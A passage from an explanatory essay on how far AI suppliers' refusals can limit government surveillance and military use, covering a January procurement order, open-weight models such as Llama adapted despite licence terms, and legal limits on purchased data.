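The calculation assumes that each company decides independently. Companies could instead follow one another's example, but Hegseth's January order pushed them all towards acceptance by making permission for any lawful use a condition of sale.

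A government can avoid suppliers' rules by running an open-weight model on its own computers. The licence may forbid surveillance or military work, but the developer can't see who breaks it. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early Llama model for intelligence work, which Meta's licence prohibited at the time. A refusal by Anthropic or OpenAI also wouldn't stop surveillance that needs no language model, such as ICE's location searches with Webloc.

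Refusal has the most effect when the supplier offers something rivals can't quickly match, such as a model that is much better at combining scattered records. Even then, the advantage may last only months. A refusal can still draw attention to a little-known practice, and OpenAI strengthened its contract within days of the dispute over Anthropic. A legal limit on purchased data would be more reliable, because it would bind the department whichever supplier it used.
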